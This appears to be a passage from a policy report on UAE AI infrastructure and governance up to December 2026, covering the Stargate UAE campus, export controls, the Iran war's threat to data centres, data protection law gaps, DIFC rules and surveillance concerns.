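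Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of the campus and will cost about $30 billion. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. Nvidia supplies the GB300 systems, Cisco supplies the networking and security, and the Japanese investor SoftBank is also a partner, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). The partners planned to switch on the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

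A May 2025 Reuters report, carried by GDN Online, cited a TrendForce estimate that a GB300 server with 72 chips draws about 140 kilowatts.

- 200,000 kilowatts ÷ 140 kilowatts per server ≈ 1,430 servers
- 1,430 servers × 72 chips ≈ 103,000 chips

This estimate assumes that all 200 megawatts go to the servers. If a fifth went to cooling and other equipment, it would fall to about 82,000 chips. Soliman's figure of roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt gives 100,000 for 200 megawatts, close to the first estimate.

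G42's November 2025 licence covered only about a third of that number. Yet Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) reported that G42 had secured the chips it needed for the first phase. The most likely explanation is that the rest would come through the American partners or later licences. The July 2026 rule removed that limit while G42 stays on the list.

The first 200 megawatts were probably not running in late November 2026. Epoch AI's database entry *OpenAI Stargate UAE* listed the site as under construction on 18 November, with no computing capacity in operation, and projected that the first two buildings would open in December. Epoch AI based that projection on a satellite image from November 2025, when both buildings were partly built, and on the progress of a similar data centre in Ajman that was more than a year late. On 26 October, EconoTimes'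 *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) also described the opening as still to come. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt around January 2028 and puts its cost at $37.9 billion, about a quarter more than the usual $30 billion figure.

### The 2026 war

In February 2026 the US and Israel began air strikes on Iran, which retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and a third in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

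In April, Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was also a potential target, with a map purportedly showing the site. Two people familiar with the project later confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack during the war.

Reuters reported in September that officials were quietly revising the plan, in an article carried as The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Its sources expected construction of the first phase to continue with extra protection, and later phases to move to several sites across the country. The options included:

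- interceptors and electronic jamming against drones and missiles
- blast-resistant concrete, with backup power and cooling
- underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's

Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan or how much the changes would cost. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under continuous review. Both accounts could be true, since the reported changes mainly affect later phases. *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict* (Combs, 2026) reports that Nvidia said in October that its plans for the region had not changed.

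Spreading the campus out would limit the damage from any one attack, but it would give the operators more sites to guard and American officials more sites to inspect.

The UAE also depends heavily on one supplier, Nvidia. Huang's resignation from the company in autumn 2026 added to the uncertainty, and Hancock (2026) warned in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* that turmoil at Nvidia could complicate the Gulf's plans.

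### Could the chips or know-how reach China?

A company in the UAE could resell chips to China. Chinese customers could also rent computing power in Abu Dhabi through a front company, and engineers could pass on what they learned from American partners.

Supporters of the exports can point to real safeguards. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology. BIS keeps an export control officer in the country, and its July 2026 rule kept the bans on certain users and uses, even for approved buyers. Smuggling chips out of Stargate UAE would also be fairly hard to hide, because they sit in large racks at a known site where American companies work.

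Controls on this generation of chips have failed elsewhere, however. In November 2026 Bloomberg traced a restricted GB300 server rack at a Chinese data centre to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte (Bonifacic, 2026, *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*). The report did not link the rack to the UAE.

Remote access is harder to police because a front company may have genuine papers and pay its bills on time, and an inspector who counts the chips will find them all in place. The operator would have to investigate who owns the customer and perhaps what it is computing. When the Commerce Department announced the licence, it did not publish the requirements that determine whether G42 must do this and how often BIS checks.

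### Is American computing power moving abroad?

Critics also object that chips in Abu Dhabi are unavailable to American companies at home. The US would have less control over an important resource, and Iran has shown that it can hit data centres in the Gulf.

In response, Commerce Department officials said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Soliman argues that the US needs capacity overseas to stay ahead of China, and that Gulf data centres can serve customers in Asia and Africa who might otherwise choose Chinese technology.

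Whether sending chips to the UAE reduces American computing capacity depends on what limits data centres in the US. If Nvidia cannot make enough chips, each one sent to Abu Dhabi is one fewer for the US, regardless of Emirati investment. But if the limit is how quickly American companies can get electricity or building permits, data centres in the Gulf add capacity that would not otherwise exist. The UAE's investment promise is also hard to assess without a published schedule, because some of the money might have gone to the US anyway.

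### Emirati money and the Trump family's crypto business

The third objection is about the motives behind the approvals. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said in July 2026 that the royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to the Trump family. She criticised the administration for then giving G42 licence-free chips and promising MGX favourable treatment.

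MGX had also used USD1, a digital currency that World Liberty issues, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance, CNBC reported in *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). USD1 is a stablecoin, and each coin is meant to be worth one dollar. The issuer of a stablecoin normally backs the coins with dollars or government bonds and keeps the interest. At 4% interest, $2 billion in reserves would earn about $80 million a year while the coins stayed in circulation.

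The Commerce Department's official reasons for the July rule were the UAE's defence partnership with the US, its help in the war with Iran and its commitment to protecting American technology. Those reasons are plausible, and the Biden administration had already licensed chips for Microsoft's data centres in the UAE. The public record does not show that the Emirati investments bought any approval.

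A conflict of interest can exist even without proof of a bargain, and the president's family had a financial interest in good relations with the man whose companies needed the administration's permission. BIS issued the July rule without a public comment period, as US export law allows, so critics had no formal chance to raise the issue beforehand. Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it.

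### What the licence conditions regulate

US export conditions cover who uses the chips and how well the operator protects them. They can require guards, secure networks, customer checks and regular reports, and the US government can cut off supplies to a company that breaks the conditions.

But the conditions are meant to protect American interests. Suppose a clinic in Sharjah rents computing power from Stargate UAE to run software that reads medical scans, and the software misses tumours. The customer check would establish who owns the clinic, and the security rules would guard the system against theft. Neither would require anyone to test the software on local patients or compensate the people it harmed.

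The agreement between Microsoft and G42 also covers data protection and responsible AI. But it binds only those two companies, so a patient or employee would probably struggle to enforce it.

The July 2026 rule loosened US export controls for the Emirati state itself. Government agencies can now receive advanced chips without a licence, along with some equipment that the US restricts for "crime control", a category that exists partly to protect human rights abroad. Residents must rely on Emirati law for protection from state surveillance or the misuse of their data.

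## Rules, gaps and criticism up to December 2026

The UAE has no federal AI statute as of December 2026, and there is no public sign of a draft. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates* lists no forthcoming AI legislation. When Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, spoke about new legislation in November 2026, the rule she mentioned was a planned Cabinet decision on self-driving vehicles, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026).

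Several binding laws apply to AI systems anyway. Lawmakers wrote most of them for other purposes, such as protecting personal data or punishing online crime.

### A data protection law without its regulations

The most important of these laws is the Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL), in force since January 2022. It covers AI systems that use information about identifiable people, such as hiring software. Under the UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021), a company needs people's consent to process their data unless an exception applies, such as a contract or the public interest. It must also collect data for a clear purpose, keep it accurate and fix mistakes.

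Article 2 exempts:

- government data and government bodies
- personal data held by the security and judicial authorities
- health, banking and credit data that other laws already protect
- companies in free zones with their own data protection law

State-owned companies are not exempt. A state-owned airline must therefore follow the PDPL, but the ministry that oversees aviation need not.

The law leaves much of its detail to executive regulations, which were due by March 2022. Eduverse's *UAE — Personal Data Protection Law (Federal Decree-Law 45/2021)*, a legal guide for education companies, found none on the official legislation portal on 20 September 2026, four and a half years after the deadline. Without them, companies have no fixed time limit for reporting a data breach. The six months companies get to comply run from the date of the regulations, so that period has not started. The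 law also leaves fines for the Cabinet to set.

Lawyers differ in what they emphasize. Eduverse's guide treats the main duties as already binding. Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) stresses that enforcement has been "elusive", because the UAE Data Office, which the law put in charge, never became fully operational and no regulator clearly oversees private companies. Both can be right, so a careful company will comply even though companies have had little reason to fear a penalty.

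### Cybercrime, the DIFC and children's accounts

The 2021 cybercrime law criminalises unauthorised access and misuse of data, as well as spreading false news online and building bots to do so. Someone who uses an AI-generated voice to commit fraud can go to prison. But the law is of little help against a company that carelessly buys a bad hiring system, because poor testing is not in itself a crime.

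The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a financial free zone, has gone further with its Regulation 10. The regulation took effect on 1 September 2023 and was among the first legal provisions in the UAE to mention AI, according to Clyde & Co's *DIFC enacts landmark regulation for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems* (2023). It applies to systems that process personal data with some autonomy and produce an output. The company that uses such a system is the "deployer", and a provider that runs it on the deployer's instructions is the "operator".

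The regulation places most of the duties on the deployer. Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026) explains that deployers are responsible for what a system does under their authority. This settles, at least for data protection, a question that the federal ethics guidelines left open. Deployers must also give users clear notice of the technology, its purpose and its possible effect on their privacy, according to Baker Botts' *DIFC Addresses Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Data Processing Through New Amendments*. Hadef & Partners' *AI and data privacy proposed changes to the DIFC Data Protection Regulations* reports that in mid-2026 the DIFC consulted on changes to Regulation 10 and on a new rule for accreditation and certification.

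On the mainland, White & Case found in 2024 that developers and users of AI had no binding duties specific to AI. A Cabinet resolution of June 2026 has since created some for social media. It bars children under 15 from having personal accounts, even with a parent's consent. Fifteen-year-olds may have accounts, but platforms must restrict risky features, including "intensive algorithmic recommendation systems", or add protections. Latham & Watkins' *UAE's Restrictions on Children's Access to Social Media* (2026) sets out the main duties:

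- Platforms must check users' ages and cannot simply ask for a date of birth. They may use official documents, a digital identity or AI that estimates age, for example from a face.
- Any method must be accurate, avoid unjustified discrimination and be open to audit by the telecoms regulator.
- Platforms may not target children with advertising based on tracking or profiling.

Platforms have until 30 June 2027 to comply. The authorities can fine or block a platform, which gives them some power over foreign companies with no office in the country. The resolution shows that the government is willing to set and enforce technical standards for AI when it considers the harm serious enough.

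The UAE's AI charter of June 2024 is much broader, with principles such as privacy, transparency, accountability and inclusive access. But like the earlier ethics guidelines, it is not legally binding.

### One wrong rejection, three sets of rules

Suppose an employer's AI system rejects a woman for an accounting job because it misreads a date on her certificate and treats the certificate as expired. Her options for doing something about it depend on the employer.

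| | Mainland company | DIFC firm | Ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of AI | Purpose of the processing, but no specific AI notice | Clear notice of the system and its purpose | None under the PDPL |
| Explanation | Information about automated decisions, on request | Information about the processing and how the system works | None under the PDPL |
| Human review | On request | On request, with exceptions | Only if the ministry or another law provides it |
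| Outside complaint | Data Office, now part of a new federal authority | Data protection commissioner | A court case against the ministry |

Although enforcement is weak, she does have rights at the mainland company. She can object to an automated decision that seriously affects her, according to Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making*. But this right has exceptions, including one for people who agreed to the automated processing in advance, which she might do by ticking a box on the application form. She can ask which decisions the company automated, but the law does not clearly entitle her to the reasons. Without them, she may never learn that the system misread a date, and so may not know what to contest.

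The PDPL is broader than the DIFC's law in one respect, because its definition of automated processing includes systems that work with limited human supervision. According to Baker McKenzie, the DIFC right to object covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A DIFC firm whose recruiter approves a screening system's rejections after a quick glance might therefore argue that a human made the decisions. It could also rely on the applicant's explicit consent, or argue that automated screening was necessary for entering into a contract.

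The DIFC applicant is still probably better off, because the zone's commissioner can act on her complaint. The commissioner issues decisions and imposes sanctions, according to Morgan Lewis. Mainland law also provides for complaints and appeals, but the mainland regulator has barely functioned.

The PDPL does not apply to the ministry. The federal AI ethics guidelines would support a challenge, but the ministry can ignore them. The applicant could use the ministry's complaints process or bring an administrative case in a federal court. To win in court, she would have to show that the decision was wrong, but the PDPL would give her no right to see the data behind it.

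Al Hammadi described much the same problem in her November speech. Her example was an AI agent that processes and issues a trade licence. She said the applicant must be treated fairly, know who is responsible and be able to contest a mistaken or biased decision. These are the right safeguards, and they would close much of the gap if the Cabinet made them binding on ministries.

### AI in the Cabinet and in law drafting

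The exemption for ministries matters more as they automate their work. The government aims to use agentic AI, which carries out tasks with limited supervision, in half of its sectors, services and processes within two years. In November 2026 it unveiled FedAI, a shared platform for this purpose, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). The platform lets federal bodies build and run AI on secure government infrastructure. Its first 17 partners include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud, according to Wamda's *Arabic.AI joins UAE government's FedAI ecosystem as founding partner* (2026).

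The 50% target will be hard to check because half of the government's services could mean half of the types of service, half of all transactions or half of the working hours. A ministry could also count a system that answers routine questions the same as one that decides who receives a benefit, although the second could do far more damage.

In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister, announced that a National AI System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026 and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state companies. Its task is to analyse decisions and give technical advice, so ministers remain legally responsible for what they decide. Cabinet discussions are private, so outsiders have no obvious way to tell how much the system influences a decision.

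The government also announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to write laws, and put a new Regulatory Intelligence Office in charge. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* describes the white paper that followed in January 2026. The proposed system would hold all the country's legislation and case law in machine-readable form, look for gaps and conflicts, draft new provisions and track their effects. Humans would set the limits and review the drafts. Al Hammadi said in November that the system should shorten the legislative cycle by up to 70% and that the government hoped to offer it to federal and local bodies in 2027.

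One of the white paper's principles is that coherence and clarity matter more than "faster law", which is in tension with a headline target for speed. The UAE's main gap in this area is the PDPL's regulations, which the government has left unfinished for years. Slow drafting is unlikely to be the cause, since the government drafted its 2021 legal reforms within months. A faster drafting tool won't help if nobody decides to issue the regulations.

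### A regulator that also promotes AI

That decision may now fall to the Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, which Sheikh Mohammed announced on 14 June 2026. It combines the federal AI Office, the telecoms regulator's digital government arm and the Data Office. AI minister Omar Al Olama leads the authority, which reports to the Cabinet.

According to *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda* (Ata, 2026), the authority will develop AI and data legislation, but also support the spread of agentic AI in government and increase AI's contribution to the economy. Morgan Lewis expects it to finish the PDPL regulations and begin real enforcement, and sees the merger as a serious attempt to end confusion over who is responsible for what.

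A single body may well regulate more competently than three weak ones, because its staff will know how AI systems work in practice. But it has the same conflict of interest as the AI council under the 2031 strategy. Strict rules on personal data could slow the projects the authority exists to encourage, and the same minister would have to choose between the rules and the projects. An independent data protection commissioner, with a secure term and the power to investigate ministries, would reduce that conflict without a comprehensive AI law. The DIFC already has its own commissioner, but with jurisdiction only inside the zone.

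### Critics on legal gaps and surveillance

Some criticism comes from people who want AI businesses to succeed. *UAE's AI rules 'prioritise innovation but run risk of gaps'* (Sertin, 2025) reported industry experts' concern that the UAE's approach could leave gaps in accountability and in the oversight of personal information. The state of the PDPL supports their concern about personal information, and the job applicant's case shows that the accountability gap is widest in government.

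A more serious criticism concerns surveillance. In December 2019 The New York Times reported that American officials believed the UAE government was using ToTok, a popular messaging app, to track users' conversations, movements and contacts. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. ToTok denied spying. The Associated Press later found that ToTok's only registered shareholder was G42, which the national security adviser controls.

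The public evidence on ToTok was incomplete. Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who examined the app, found no hidden way of breaking into phones. The app requested access to data such as contacts and location, as many apps do. Any spying would therefore have happened after the data reached the company, where users could not see it. The PDPL would now cover a mainland company that ran such an app, but it does not apply to data held by the security authorities.

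Dubai Police's Oyoon programme, launched in 2018, uses AI to recognise faces and analyse footage from cameras around the city. It can help catch criminals, but because of the PDPL exemption, anyone it wrongly identifies cannot use that law to see or correct the police's data.

Human rights groups say public complaints can be dangerous. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that the Emirati activist Ahmed Mansoor was targeted with phone spyware in 2016. Police arrested him in 2017, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2018 over his posts online. The cybercrime law now sets a minimum of one year in prison for spreading false news or rumours online. A journalist reporting that a ministry's AI was wrongly refusing benefits would have to weigh that risk, especially if officials disputed the evidence.

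These cases make it harder to trust official assurances, and they help explain why independent oversight matters so much to critics. They do not show that the UAE's newer AI systems are spying on people.

### How much say does civil society have?

*AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025) is the fullest academic comparison of AI governance in the six Gulf monarchies. The researchers studied each country's national AI strategy, along with related laws, policies and media reports. Two of them coded the documents separately, using a prepared list of themes, and then compared results. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

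Researchers describe the Gulf's approach as "soft regulation". In 2024 the region produced four AI governance documents, such as strategies and guidelines, but only one new legal provision on AI. The researchers warn that ethical principles without enforcement can become "ethicswashing", a way to look responsible without changing anything. They also found that civil society had a limited role across the region.

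Yet they rated the UAE's involvement of outside groups as "relatively robust", tied with Saudi Arabia's as the best in the Gulf. That rating looks generous, since their examples of participants are G42, the Abu Dhabi start-up hub Hub71 and the AI university MBZUAI, all with close ties to the state. They also count the PDPL as evidence of the government's commitment to including others, although it exempts the government's own data, and they fault Kuwait's data rules for the same exemption.

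Albous and colleagues acknowledge that documents cannot show what officials actually do, and that their study stops in January 2025. Officials can promise consultation in a strategy and never hold it, or consult people without writing it down. The finding about civil society is still credible because it fits the UAE's limits on political parties and public criticism.

### Flexibility, targeted laws and adoption

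Defenders of the UAE's approach say a comprehensive law can go out of date. Asress Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University in London, told Sertin that laws like the EU's are extremely hard to change and can threaten technological progress. The EU's decision to postpone its high-risk rules partly supports this argument. But the argument applies less well to the UAE, where the government can amend laws quickly.

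A better defence is that targeted laws can protect people without a general statute. The social media resolution has clear duties, a deadline and regulators with power to act, and the planned decision on self-driving vehicles could do the same for transport. This approach works where officials have identified a problem and want to solve it. It is less reliable for the state's own systems, because the Cabinet would have to impose duties on its own ministries.

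In Geneva in July 2026, Al Olama called for stronger international institutions to deal with AI. These could help with risks that cross borders, such as the misuse of downloadable models, but they would do little for someone whose licence application a ministry had wrongly refused.

Officials can also point to widespread AI use. Microsoft estimated that 64% of the UAE's working-age population used generative AI in the second half of 2025, the highest share in the world. Singapore, which also has no comprehensive AI law, came second with 60.9%. Figures from two countries are not enough to show that light regulation encourages people to use AI.

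The rest of the ranking does not fit that conclusion. Ireland reached 44.6%, France 44.0% and Spain 41.8%, all under the EU's AI Act, while the United States, which has no comprehensive federal AI law, reached 28.3%. Wealth, internet access, training and government campaigns may explain more of the difference than AI law. The EU's duties for high-risk systems had not begun in 2025, so the figures cannot show whether those duties reduce adoption.

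Microsoft also has billions of dollars invested in the UAE, although that alone is no reason to reject its estimate. The bigger problem is that the estimate counts users, most of whom probably ask a chatbot for help with work or study. It doesn't measure how often AI systems make wrong decisions or whether the people affected can get those decisions corrected.

Calls for clearer rules have also appeared in the domestic press. In October 2026, Al Bayan, a newspaper belonging to the Dubai government's media group, published *الإمارات تكتب قانون المستقبل*, a column in which Nidal Al Tunaiji asked who reviews an algorithm's decision and who answers for its mistakes. Al Tunaiji wanted legislation to divide responsibility among the developers, operators and users of AI systems. The column praises the country's ambitions and presents good AI law as a way for the UAE to lead, which is perhaps the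 argument most likely to persuade its government.
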